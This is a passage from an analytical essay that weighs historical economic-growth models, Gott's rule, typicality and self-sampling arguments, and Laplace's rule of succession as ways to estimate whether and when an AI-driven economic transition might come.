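Growth in economic output has held up better than population growth, so later writers mostly used output. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, used world population, world output and several stock-market indices. They found that many different end dates fitted almost equally well. The best-fitting dates were 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones and 2067 for the S&P. They then added waves that become more frequent as the end date approaches, and settled on 2052, plus or minus 10 years.

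The margin is too narrow. Extra waves will improve the fit to almost any bumpy series, and all three dates from the simpler curve fall outside the final range. The population date had also moved from 2026 (with data up to 1958) to 2078 (with data up to 1998), because a new fit has to give a later date when growth slows.

Johansen and Sornette took a mathematical singularity as the sign of a coming change of regime, like the point at which water boils, and not as a forecast of infinite population. Since population growth had peaked about 80 years before their predicted date, they thought the change might already have begun. This is a reasonable way to interpret an impossible result, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because a slowdown now supports it as well as an acceleration would. The theory also leaves the new regime unspecified, so even a world of slow growth and ageing populations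 would qualify.

David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). He used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He added random shocks to the hyperbolic equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention could shift all later history. He hoped this would make an infinite economy possible but not inevitable. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, but starting from the economy of 2019, the chance of never reaching infinity was still only about 1 in 10^69. The median date for reaching it was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

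That range covers the randomness in the model and the uncertainty in its parameters, but not the chance that the model is wrong. We can see how much this matters by comparing the model with recent growth. Without the shocks, a curve with a B of 0.55 that ends in 2047 has the economy growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019. The real economy doubled in the 19 years to 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. Putting that rate into the formula for the years left gives 50 years, or 2069, which is outside Roodman's range.

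In his post for Open Philanthropy, Roodman fitted the model only to the data before a given date and compared its forecast with what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, while all four figures since 1990 were low relative to the forecasts. Growth was thus too fast for a steady hyperbola in the nineteenth century and has been too slow in recent decades. He also ran the model forward from 10,000 BCE. The median date at which output became infinite was 1527, but in one of twenty sample histories this happened by 3000 BCE, and in others it had not happened by 5000 CE. Even someone in ancient Egypt who knew the exact equation could not have predicted the millennium in which it would happen.

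Roodman did not believe output could become infinite either. In his equation, for example, each invention takes effect everywhere at once, whereas real inventions take time to spread. When he added natural resources that growth depletes, his simulated economy shot up and then collapsed. He concluded that the human economy is unstable and could spike or plunge, and he thought AI was the most plausible cause of a new explosion in growth.

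### Hanson's growth modes

The same history can also look like a few sudden jumps between periods of steady growth. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides estimates of world output since two million BC into growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly constant pace. A hyperbola fitted the data with an average error of 10%, and its end date was 2004. Three exponential modes with gradual transitions between them reduced the error to 1.7%.

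| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Total growth during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | not known | about 65,000-fold |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150-fold | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145-fold | over 580-fold by 2000 |

The first row is not an economy, but Hanson included it because there could be no human economy until animals with large brains had evolved. The doubling time for industry is 6.3 years, though the world economy has never grown that fast. Hanson's model allows for this because its change from farming to industry is so gradual that it was only half complete in 2020. But the model still implies growth of about 5.5% a year by then, well above the actual rate.

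To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson assumed that the economy would grow by a similar factor before it arrived as before earlier modes, and that growth would speed up by a similar factor. The second assumption gives doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Within about six years of becoming noticeable, such growth would increase the economy by a larger factor than all the growth since two million BC.

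The dates are much less definite. Hanson obtained 1963, 1976, 1996, 2032, 2066, 2067, 2072, 2075, 2120 and 2162, depending on which earlier mode he copied and how he measured its size. Three of the ten had passed before he wrote. He also checked what his preferred model would have shown with data only up to 1900. It gave nearly the right doubling time for industry but put the middle of the change at 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of speed.

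All of this comes from two changes of mode within the human economy, or three with the start of hunting. Two speed-ups of similar size could easily be a coincidence. Hanson himself wrote in another version of the paper only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. In *The great cycle rule*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he said that we cannot be very sure of such patterns but would be crazy to ignore them. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) used a different model, based on the supply of investment, and put fast growth about a century and a half away.

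The growth modes are more useful for comparing the odds of a jump to a new mode in different eras than for naming a year. Hanson suggested that the number of chances to discover a new mode might rise with the size of the economy. A simpler version of this idea is that each doubling of output carries the same chance of a jump. By his figures, there have been two jumps in about 26 doublings since hunting began, or roughly 8% per doubling. In the farming era, when output took 909 years to double, the chance would have been 0.9% per century. At today's growth of about 3% a year, output doubles every 23 years, and the chance would be about 30% per century. That is more than thirty times as high as it was for most of recorded history.

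The 30% is based on only two jumps and could be badly wrong, but the contrast between the eras depends only on the growth rates and the assumption that doublings matter more than years. The same assumption gives every later century of 3% growth the same 30%, so the present is unusual compared with the past but not with a future in which growth continues at today's rate.

### How much the early data can show

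In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up greatly around the Industrial Revolution but doubts that this continued an older trend of acceleration. Most economic historians describe a change from one kind of economy to another, with new sources of energy, new institutions and organized research. One large acceleration of this kind, spread over a few centuries, would explain the modern figures as well as a hyperbola would.

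Deciding between the two requires good figures for the centuries before 1500, and there are hardly any. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Even estimates made in the 1970s of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. When Garfinkel fitted the hyperbolic equation to the standard population series up to 1700, his range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, so he could not rule out zero. If the world economy is growing at 3% a year, output would become infinite in 67 years with a B of 0.5, in 333 years with a B of 0.1, and never with a B of zero.

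In comments on the post, Paul Christiano showed that the evidence for accelerating growth depends heavily on the estimated population in the year 1. If the population grew fivefold between then and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have produced a 13,000-fold rise. Nobody thinks it rose nearly that much, so growth must have sped up. But if the population only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a rise of about 100-fold over the earlier 10,000 years. That is quite believable, so growth need not have sped up.

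Some published population estimates show no acceleration in growth during the farming era. Roodman's series starts with 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, and Johansen and Sornette give about 300 million for 2,000 years ago. That increase takes a little over six doublings, or about 1,600 years for each. Johansen and Sornette then give 600 million some 1,600 years later, so the next doubling took about as long. Other estimates for the year 1 are lower and do show acceleration.

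Roodman replied that Garfinkel had partly tested the wrong claim, because Garfinkel often wrote as if a hyperbola needed a B of 1, as in Kremer's theory, when any B above zero leads to infinity in a finite time. Roodman also objected that nobody can say which account fits better without a precise statistical model of the errors, which few of the rival accounts have. Garfinkel largely accepted both points, but they don't make up for the missing data. Roodman's own estimate of B, 0.55, also draws on the modern acceleration, which the two sides interpret differently.

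Roodman conceded that growth might accelerate in jumps, as his test on the nineteenth century had suggested. But he was unsure whether this should change anyone's estimate of the chance of an explosion, since a series of ever faster jumps like Hanson's would also end in a singularity if it continued. Garfinkel agreed that someone who believed in two past jumps should think at least one more was probable. They therefore disagreed much less about whether growth could accelerate again than about whether anyone can calculate when.

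Christiano thought the record justified only a "maybe, maybe not" about an acceleration soon, but he still regarded this as a big change from the common assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. He seems to be right about both, since Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, treats it as undisputed that growth since the Industrial Revolution has been far faster than in any earlier period.

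### Why growth stopped accelerating

Kremer's explanation requires people to have more children as their incomes rise. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy describes how, from about 1880, families in the richest countries instead became smaller as incomes rose. World population growth kept rising until around 1970 because medicine and better food were cutting death rates in poorer countries. But in the countries where most new technology came from, new ideas still raised output without the higher output leading to more people who could find ideas.

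On this account, growth should have stopped accelerating soon afterwards, and it did. Since 1900, income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at about 2% a year, with no upward trend. A short calculation shows why growth would settle at a steady rate. Suppose R researchers improve technology, A, at a rate of cR/A^d, where d is greater than zero because ideas get harder to find. To keep technology improving at a steady rate g, the number of researchers has to grow at a rate of d × g. If the number of researchers can grow only at a rate n, technology eventually improves at a rate of n/d. For example, if d is 1 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, technology eventually improves by 1% a year.

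This explanation is incomplete. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7%. This was partly because a rising share of workers went into research, which made up for slower population growth. That share cannot rise for ever, so the theory implies that growth will slow without some new source of researchers. Roodman thought economists had no explanation of steady growth as simple as their explanation of acceleration, and he left open whether the past century was a pause in acceleration or a permanent change.

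### If AI replaces labour

AI could restore the missing link, because an economy can use its output to build more computers, even though higher output no longer leads to more people. Suppose the researchers in the calculation above are machines, and the economy spends a fixed share of its output on making more of them. Better technology lets each machine help build more machines, so their number grows at a rate of sA, for some constant s. Steady progress at rate g requires the number of researchers to grow at d × g. But sA rises as technology improves and eventually exceeds d × g, whatever d and g are. Growth then accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find.

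In a numerical example from Roodman, labour, capital, skills and technology each start at 1 unit, and the economy produces 1 unit of output. If investment doubles all four inputs in a generation, output rises fourfold, because the economy uses twice the resources twice as efficiently. In the next generation it has four times as much to invest, so it adds 4 units to each input instead of 1. Each input triples from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. In the generation after that, each input rises from 6 to 42, and output rises 49-fold. Standard textbook models rule out this acceleration by assuming that labour and technology grow at fixed rates, whatever the economy produces.

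Davidson concluded from such models that AI able to replace human workers could plausibly bring explosive growth, which he defined as more than 30% a year, within this century. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then researchers at Epoch AI, reached a similar view in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). Besides the restored feedback, they cited how quickly the AI workforce could expand and the large one-off gain that automation itself would bring. If AI added ten workers for every human one, and labour earned 60% of income, a common textbook formula gives a fourfold rise in output (11^0.6) with no new factories or technology. Spread over five years, that is 33% a year, but over ten years it is only 15%. Whether growth counts as explosive can therefore depend on how fast companies adopt AI.

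Past automation is the most obvious evidence against this. Machines took over most farm work and much factory work during the twentieth century, yet growth stayed near 2%. Supporters answer that people were still essential to the remaining tasks, so the supply of people still limited the whole economy. That answer is sound, but it also means the condition is hard to meet. As with Thorstad's point about slow steps, if people must still do even a fifth of the work, their share can hold back the whole economy.

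Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They took regulation and physical bottlenecks most seriously. Governments might forbid AI to do many kinds of work, and a vast AI workforce would still need power stations, mines and chip factories that take years to build. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace labour broadly, but that high confidence in it was not justified.

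Like Good's argument, these models describe what would happen after AI became able to do nearly all human work, but they don't include a date for that. A forecaster has to get the date from evidence about AI itself, and a growth curve from 10,000 BCE to 2019 contains almost no such evidence.

### Whether the record gives a date

The hyperbolic fits give dates from 2004 to 2078, which differ by far more than their stated margins of error. Population fell below its fitted curve in the 1990s, and output has been growing more slowly than Roodman's curve implies. Several fits give dates around the middle of this century, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they use many of the same guesses about ancient populations and the same modern acceleration. A hyperbola fitted to any series that has recently sped up will reach its singularity fairly soon after the data end.

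Economic growth is now more than thirty times as fast as it was in the farming era, for reasons that people at the time hardly foresaw. A forecast that growth will stay at 2 or 3% for the next thousand years therefore needs an argument as much as a forecast of acceleration does, especially because, as Karnofsky argues, growth cannot continue at today's rate for many thousands of years. An economist who knew this history but nothing about AI would have good reason to think a transition more likely in the twenty-first century than in the twelfth, but hardly any reason to think it more likely in the 2040s than in the 2140s.

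## The argument that no period is likely to be special

Some critics think they can doubt a coming transition without looking at growth data at all. Human history may turn out to be very long, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the period that matters most happened to be ours. This is the typicality argument, which has four steps:

1. Human history, past and future, contains a very large number of periods.
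2. Before looking at specific evidence, we should treat our own period as a random draw from all of them.
3. The prior probability that ours is the special one is therefore very low.
4. The specific evidence is too weak to overcome such a low prior.

The argument is attractive because it requires no knowledge of AI or economics. Its supporters often call it Copernican, after Copernicus, who argued that the Earth is not the centre of the universe. Its strength depends on what we count as a period, and on whether a low prior for "the most important time in history" implies a low prior for a transition.

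### Gott's rule

In 1969 J. Richard Gott, later an astrophysicist at Princeton, visited the Berlin Wall and wondered how long it would last. The physicist Carlton Caves quotes his account in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). If the moment of his visit was not special, Gott had a 50% chance of seeing the Wall in the middle half of its life. At the start of that middle half, the Wall's remaining life would be three times its age, and at the end it would be a third of its age. The Wall was eight years old, so Gott could estimate a 50% chance that it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years after his visit.

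Gott published the method in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), using a 95% range. Let T be the total time something lasts, and let X be the fraction of that time that has already passed. If the present moment is not special, X is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The past is XT and the future is (1 − X)T, so the future is at least Y times as long as the past whenever X is no more than 1/(1 + Y). This gives

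P(future ≥ Y × past) = 1/(1 + Y).

The chance that the future is more than 39 times as long as the past is 1/40, and the chance that it is more than 1/39 as long is 39/40. There is thus a 95% chance that the future is between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. Gott took *Homo sapiens* to be 200,000 years old, so under this rule our species has a 95% chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

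AI research is about 70 years old, so the same rule gives it between 1.8 and 2,730 more years. That range is too wide to be useful, but the formula also gives the chance that the field ends by any particular date. If it ends only when it builds AGI, the chance of AGI within t years is t/(70 + t), which is 12.5% within ten years and 51% by 2100. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have not happened yet, gives nearly the same figures. Assuming that the present is an ordinary moment in the history of AI research therefore implies a high chance of AGI this century.

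The result depends on when we start counting. If we start at the origin of our species, 300,000 years ago, the chance of a transition in the next century is 0.03%. If we start with farming, it is 1%, and if we start with AI research in 1956, it is 59%. Gott's rule gives no basis for choosing among these starting points. It also implies a hazard rate of 1 divided by a field's age, so the yearly chance of success is highest when the field is new. For AI, that rate is 1.4% a year today but was 10% a year in 1966, when the rule would have given even odds of AGI by 1976.

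Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports several tests. On the day his *Nature* article appeared, 44 plays and musicals were running in New York. By 2007, 40 of them had closed, all within the predicted range. Of the 313 world leaders in power when the article appeared, the predictions held for 295 and failed for 17, with one case undecided. That is close to 95%, but the predictions are easy to satisfy because the upper limit of the range is 1,521 times the lower one. For Elizabeth II, who had then reigned for 41 years, the range ran from about one more year to 1,611.

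Caves tried a stricter test. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six dogs older than ten, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, that the dog would not live to twice its age. By Gott's rule each dog had a 50% chance of living that long, so Gott should have expected to gain $3,000 from the six bets. Gott declined. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, reports that he would have won all six.

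Gott replies that the rule applies to a random dog or to the whole sample, and that the oldest dogs are special by definition. Caves agrees that about half of any mixed group of dogs are in the first half of their lives. But a forecaster normally knows how old the thing is. Let S(t) be the share of such things that last at least t years. If something has reached age t, its chance of lasting another Yt years is S((1 + Y)t)/S(t). This equals Gott's 1/(1 + Y) only if S(t) is proportional to 1/t, which means that half of the things that reach any age also reach twice that age. This isn't true of dogs, because they have a typical lifespan.

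Caves concludes that Gott's rule is the best available only when we cannot identify any time scale. Gott instead uses it when there may well be a time scale but he does not know it, and he accepts that estimates using more data can be more accurate. On either view, knowledge about the process should replace the rule. Forecasters know much more about AI than its age, including how fast computing power has grown, so 51% by 2100 is at most a starting figure.

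### What to count

In 2024 the essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, used the typicality argument against the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had predicted that AI would soon transform the world. DeBoer assumed that our species has existed for 250,000 years and, conservatively, will last another 50,000. He wrote that a life of 100 years is about .33% of that total, so he saw little reason to expect it to overlap with the most important period in history. The correct figure is 0.033%, a tenth of his, which strengthens his argument. He accepted that a time could be special but considered this an extraordinary claim, especially since people naturally tend to overrate their own time.

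If everyone who ever lived had followed deBoer's advice, nearly all of them would have been right. The exceptions would be people who lived in periods that really were special, and they could not have learned this from his arithmetic. A Manchester mill owner in 1800, for example, could have used it to conclude that nothing unusual was happening, even though the Industrial Revolution was under way.

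Scott Alexander replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the answer depends on how the events are spread over history. Asteroids strike regardless of what people are doing, so calendar years are the right thing to count. Great playwrights are more likely to appear when more people are alive. Inventions depend on technical and economic progress, most of which is recent.

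| What is counted | An event it suits | Share that falls in one lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | The largest asteroid strike | 0.03% |
| People ever born | The birth of the greatest playwright | 7% |
| Proportional growth in world output | The most important invention | about 20% |
| Proportional growth in productivity | The most important invention | about 15% |

The last two rows cover only deBoer's life so far, in which world output rose from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year. That increase equals two-thirds of today's output, but Alexander preferred to count proportional growth, because a change that raises a harvest from 10 bushels to 100 matters more than one that raises it from 10,000 to 10,100.

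Alexander is right that calendar years are the wrong unit for inventions. Nuclear weapons were less likely to appear in a given century of the Stone Age than in the twentieth. DeBoer himself mentioned the 7% figure, and he objected to counting progress because growth has slowed since about 1970. Even the slower growth is many times faster than growth in the farming era, so the slowdown lowers the figure but leaves it far above 0.03%.

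In *Copernicanism and the typicality in time*, Ćirković and Balbi (2019) make the more general objection that being typical in time, unlike being typical in space, has no clear meaning until someone restricts the context, for example to the lifetime of the Sun. They add that this does not make us atypical. Their argument implies that deBoer's 300,000 years were a choice, and that other choices would have been just as defensible.

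Alexander's 20% also depends on how far back growth is counted. When output triples, it doubles about 1.6 times, which is 20% of all proportional growth only if there have been eight doublings in total. Eight doublings go back just a few centuries. On Robin Hanson's figures for his growth modes, there have been about 26 doublings since hunting began, which lowers deBoer's share to 6%.

To turn the shares into a forecast, Alexander settled on 15% as the chance that the greatest single advance so far had happened in deBoer's lifetime. Changes as large as farming or industry have happened twice, so he doubled this to get a prior of about 30% that a singularity of that size happens during one's life.

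But the 15% is the probability that the greatest advance fell within a certain stretch of history, assuming it has already happened. We already know that farming and industry came long before deBoer was born. A forecast depends on how often such changes happen per unit of progress and how much progress is still to come. Alexander noticed this gap, which also affects his figure for the singularity, when he discussed the end of the world. He wrote that the 7% figure measures how surprised we should be if the apocalypse came in our lifetime, but is not the chance that it will, since humanity might last for millions of years.

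His 30% is reasonable anyway. Hanson's growth modes suggest a rate of about 8% per doubling, which gives a 25% chance of another such change in an eighty-year life at 3% growth. That makes a transition in our lifetimes fairly likely, though no more likely than in later lifetimes with the same growth.

### The most influential time

The philosopher William MacAskill has given the most careful version of the typicality argument, though he applies it to influence, meaning the good that direct spending can do at a given time, rather than to when transformative AI will arrive. He considers the claim that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

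MacAskill bases his prior on the *self-sampling assumption*, which he takes from Nick Bostrom. Under this assumption, each of us should reason as if we were a random sample from all the people in our reference class. If Scotland has 5.4 million people, for example, the prior probability that a given Scot is among its 100 funniest is 100 in 5.4 million. MacAskill notes that Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. At a billion people per century, that would be ten thousand trillion people. If humanity also settled 0.1% of the stars in the galaxy, there would be about a trillion trillion people. The prior probability of being among the million most influential of them would be one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of being dealt a royal flush three times in a row.

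MacAskill answers the objection that unlikely things happen all the time by arguing that our being so influential is not just unlikely but "fishy". Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of 1 in 10^68, yet we readily believe that we saw it. But if the pack came out in perfect order, we should suspect that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, someone who concludes that they live at the most influential time ever should suspect a mistake in their reasoning, because such mistakes are much more common than times that really are the most influential.

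He gives reasons to expect people to mistakenly think their own time is special. We notice what is happening around us more easily than we imagine future events, and people who want more action against extinction risks have a motive to exaggerate them. One of his examples is Li Si, an adviser in ancient China who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals at once because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". This example fits his argument poorly, since Qin did go on to unify China, and emperors ruled there for most of the next two thousand years.

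The *Bayes factor* measures the strength of evidence as how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. Even if only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior is 1 in 100 million, and raising it to 1 in 10 requires a Bayes factor of more than 10 million. MacAskill says a randomized trial with a just-significant result has a Bayes factor of about 3, and he doubts that informal arguments about the future deserve a much larger one.

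In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill estimated the Bayes factor in another way. He supposed that one century in a hundred gives its inhabitants seemingly strong evidence that they live at the most influential time, which he thought a cautious guess given the founding of the great religions, the Reformation and the world wars. Such evidence would have a Bayes factor of at most 100, so it could raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 only to about 1 in 1,000. After allowing for some general ways in which the present is unusual, he put the probability that this is the most influential time between 0.1% and 1%, though he called this range very unstable.

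MacAskill's other main argument is inductive. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, knew nothing of most threats to humanity and thought slavery was natural. They would have done more good by passing their money on to us than by spending it. The same is true, though less clearly, of someone in 1920 or 1970. If influence has grown because knowledge has grown, and knowledge will keep growing, then people in later centuries should be more influential than we are.

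### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen objects that MacAskill has changed the question. Derek Parfit and others called the present era the hinge of history because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity survives and grows to an enormous population. If we knew that version was true, we would have no reason to worry about extinction.

We could instead say only that the *expected* number of future people is enormous, which allows for a real chance of extinction soon. But then the prior is no longer tiny. If N is the number of people, the chance of being a particular one of them is E(1/N), the average of 1/N over all the possibilities. This can be much larger than 1/E(N), which is 1 divided by the average number of people.

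Suppose, for example, that you hold one ticket in a raffle, and there is a 10% chance that the organizers sold only 10 tickets and a 90% chance that they sold a million. The expected number of tickets is about 900,000, so 1/E(N) is about 1 in 900,000. But your chance of winning is 10% of 1 in 10 plus 90% of 1 in a million, or about 1%. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that they sold only 10 tickets, which hardly affects the expected number.

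In Mogensen's example, there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If it is, 1 in 7,700 of them are among the million most influential people still to live. This possibility gives a prior of at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000. MacAskill's figure was one in a million trillion, so a modest chance of early extinction raises the prior by thirteen orders of magnitude.

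A prior of 1 in 77,000 is still low because the claim is about a million individuals out of billions. If we count centuries instead, a 10% chance that this century is humanity's last gives at least a 10% chance that it is the most influential one left. MacAskill had anticipated part of this objection in a March 2020 correction to his earlier essay, where he explained that his prior applied only if civilization lasts a given number of centuries. With that condition his mathematics is right, but his very low numbers apply only to the claim that we both are extremely influential and have a vast future ahead of us.

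Mogensen also finds the inductive argument puzzling, because people in the past shaped everything that came after them, including us. MacAskill can call them less influential only because he excludes what they could have achieved by investing, and Mogensen thinks MacAskill never makes clear what counts as investing. The argument also assumes that we are more influential than everyone before us, which the self-sampling assumption makes very unlikely. MacAskill therefore has to accept that ordinary historical evidence can overcome such a low prior.

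### From influence to timing

Most of the reason for MacAskill's low prior does not apply to the question of when a transition will happen. Only one century can be the most influential, so each extra century lowers the chance that it is ours. But knowing that humanity will last a billion years would give us no evidence about whether machines will replace human labour early or late in that time.

If the transition were equally likely to come in any of the next ten million centuries, each century would have a 1 in 10 million chance. Yet Holden Karnofsky counts two changes of that size in the last hundred centuries. An even spread would mean that humans, who invented farming, steam engines and computers within 10,000 years, will probably need hundreds of millions more years for the next step. A vast future population may even depend on a transition, since settling other stars would take far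 better technology than ours. If so, most people will live after the transition, and we are unusually early whether it comes in 2050 or 5050.

People who expect a transition soon may be misjudging the evidence because of the same biases as people who think they live at the hinge of history. But a forecaster who starts with a more reasonable prior needs much less evidence. Karnofsky's count gives a prior of about 2% per century. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 raises that to 17%, and a factor of 100 raises it to 67%. A factor of 100 would raise MacAskill's prior of 1 in 100 million only to 1 in 1 million.

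The inductive argument can even support the other side. If the knowledge and tools needed for a transition have been accumulating, the hazard rate has probably been rising and may well rise further. Later centuries would then have higher hazard rates than ours, if no transition comes first. But a transition can come well before the hazard rate peaks.

### Growth at this rate cannot last

Karnofsky replies to the typicality argument that we don't need to treat our period as a random draw, because we can see that it is unusual. In *This Can't Go On*, he supposes that the world economy keeps growing at 2% a year, which is below its current rate. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and we could not get beyond it in that time even at the speed of light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies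 the size of today's world economy. Karnofsky concludes that growth at this pace can last for at most about 82 more centuries, which makes this one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be.

Limits on energy come sooner. According to the physics blog Do the Math, energy use growing by 2.3% a year would equal the entire output of the Sun in about 1,350 years. Growth at that rate multiplies energy use by ten every century, and the galaxy has about 100 billion stars, so energy use would equal their combined output only about 1,100 years later.

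However, economic value can grow without using more matter or energy, since a better song uses no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky responded to this objection in a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *This Can't Go On*, he agreed that the comparison with atoms was an intuition pump and not an airtight argument. He added that if people found some arrangement of matter with astronomical value, he would expect a sudden jump in growth rather than thousands of years of growth at 2%.

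The argument holds even if the estimated limit is far too low, because exponential growth would soon reach a much higher one. At 2% a year, a limit ten times higher allows only 116 more years of growth. One commenter on the forum proposed basing the limit on the Bekenstein bound, a theoretical maximum on how much information a region of space can hold, instead of on atoms. For the galaxy, this is about 4 × 10^106 bits. If the economy could grow by that factor, 2% growth would last about 12,400 years instead of 8,200. Growth could continue for much longer only if the value of each bit also kept rising without limit.

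So the present is very probably unusual, but the unusual period lasts 8,000 years or more. Someone in the year 6000, after 4,000 more years of 2% growth, could make the same argument about their century. If a transition were certain to happen within the next 82 centuries and equally likely in each, the probability of it happening this century would be 1.2%. The argument also doesn't establish that a transition will happen at all. Karnofsky lists stagnation and collapse alongside explosive growth as ways the present growth rate could end, and growth could fade over several centuries without any transition.

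MacAskill makes the same criticism, though he considers fast growth the best argument for thinking our time unusually influential. If there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth, then each of our 82 centuries has about a 0.12% chance of being that time. This is near the bottom of the range he gave in 2019, and about 12,000 times the 1 in 10 million that comes from spreading the chance evenly over a billion years. One widely accepted fact about economic growth therefore has the effect of a Bayes factor of about 12,000, although MacAskill doubted that the informal arguments for our importance deserved a factor much above 3.

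### How fast a low prior can change

Alexander gives an example of how little a low prior may matter. The chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but a baby who sees the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that figure. The sign is strong evidence because hardly anyone born elsewhere would see it. One of deBoer's readers compared his argument to telling passengers who have just watched a wing fall off their plane that crashes are rare.

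Evidence about a transition has to meet the same standard. A widespread feeling of living at a turning point doesn't meet it, because people in many other centuries have felt the same way. A machine that could do most of its designers' work would be much better evidence, because a world with such a machine is far more likely to be close to a transition than a world without one.

People can also go wrong by assuming that their own time is typical. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes two cases in *Newton's System of the World and Comets*. In the first century BC, the Roman poet Lucretius noticed that shipbuilding, music and philosophy were still improving. He inferred that the world must be young, since an old one would have perfected these arts long ago. In 1724, Isaac Newton told his relative John Conduitt that the human race could not be very old, because writing, ocean-going ships,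 printing and needles had all appeared within recorded history.

Both men correctly observed that progress was fast, but they assumed it had always been fast, when people had in fact lived for hundreds of thousands of years with hardly any. Gwern points out that someone who reasoned this way at a random moment since 50,000 BC would probably have seen no recent progress and correctly inferred that humanity was ancient. Newton happened to live in the only period when his argument could have misled people, which lasted about 400 years, or 0.8% of that time.

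These cases also show that an unusual pace of change gives little evidence about when a transformation will come. Lucretius saw rapid improvement some 1,800 years before the Industrial Revolution, and Newton saw it a few decades before. In 1602 the Italian astrologer Tommaso Campanella wrote that the last hundred years had contained more history than the previous four thousand. He believed until his death that a new age was about to begin. He was right that the pace had changed, but the Industrial Revolution began more than a century after he died.

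## Models that give every year an equal chance

Forecasters who distrust both growth curves and the feeling of living at a turning point can start from the fact that researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956 and have not yet succeeded. They can then assume that every year of research has the same unknown chance of success. Depending on when they start counting and how hard the task seemed at the outset, this model can give AGI by 2100 a probability of less than 1% or more than 50%, even though it treats 1957, 2026 and 2100 alike and so seems to leave no room for a special era.

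### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, also works for things that have never happened. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, explains it with a billiard table instead of calculus:

1. Roll a ball so that it is equally likely to stop anywhere between the left and right edges of the table. Its distance from the left edge, as a share of the table's width, stands for the unknown yearly chance of success.
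2. Roll another ball for each year of research. If it stops to the left of the first ball, that year is a success, and if it stops to the right, the year is a failure. When the first ball is a tenth of the way across, each later ball has a one in ten chance of success.
3. After n failures and no successes, the first ball is the leftmost of n + 1 balls.
4. These balls leave n + 2 gaps, counting the ones at the edges. The next ball is equally likely to land in any gap, and only one gap is to the left of the first ball. The chance of success next year is therefore 1/(n + 2).

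If 1957 was the first full year of trying to build AGI, there have been 70 failures by the end of 2026, and the chance of success in 2027 is 1/72, or 1.4%. For a longer period, we multiply the chances of failure, which are 71/72 for 2027, 72/73 for 2028 and so on up to 144/145 for 2100. Almost everything cancels, leaving a 71/145 chance of no AGI by 2100 and a 74/145 chance, or about 51%, of AGI by then. In general, after n failures, the chance of success within the next m years is m/(n + m + 1).

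The estimated chance of AGI in a single year falls from 1/72 in 2027 to 1/145 in 2100, but too slowly for failure to continue forever. After 70 failures, the chance of another thousand is only 7%. Zabell (1989) describes a similar result that the philosopher C. D. Broad drew attention to. If the first m balls drawn from an urn of n balls are black, the chance that all n are black is (m + 1)/(n + 1), which is small unless m is large relative to n. Philosophers at the time thought this was a serious setback for Laplace's approach. Anyone who applies the rule to AGI therefore assumes that AGI is possible and will eventually arrive.

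### Where to start and how long a trial lasts

As with Gott's rule, the result depends on the start date. People have always wanted to save themselves work, so a forecaster could count every year since 10,000 BC as a failure to automate all work. That gives 12,025 failures and a 74/12,100 chance of AGI by 2100, or about 0.6%.

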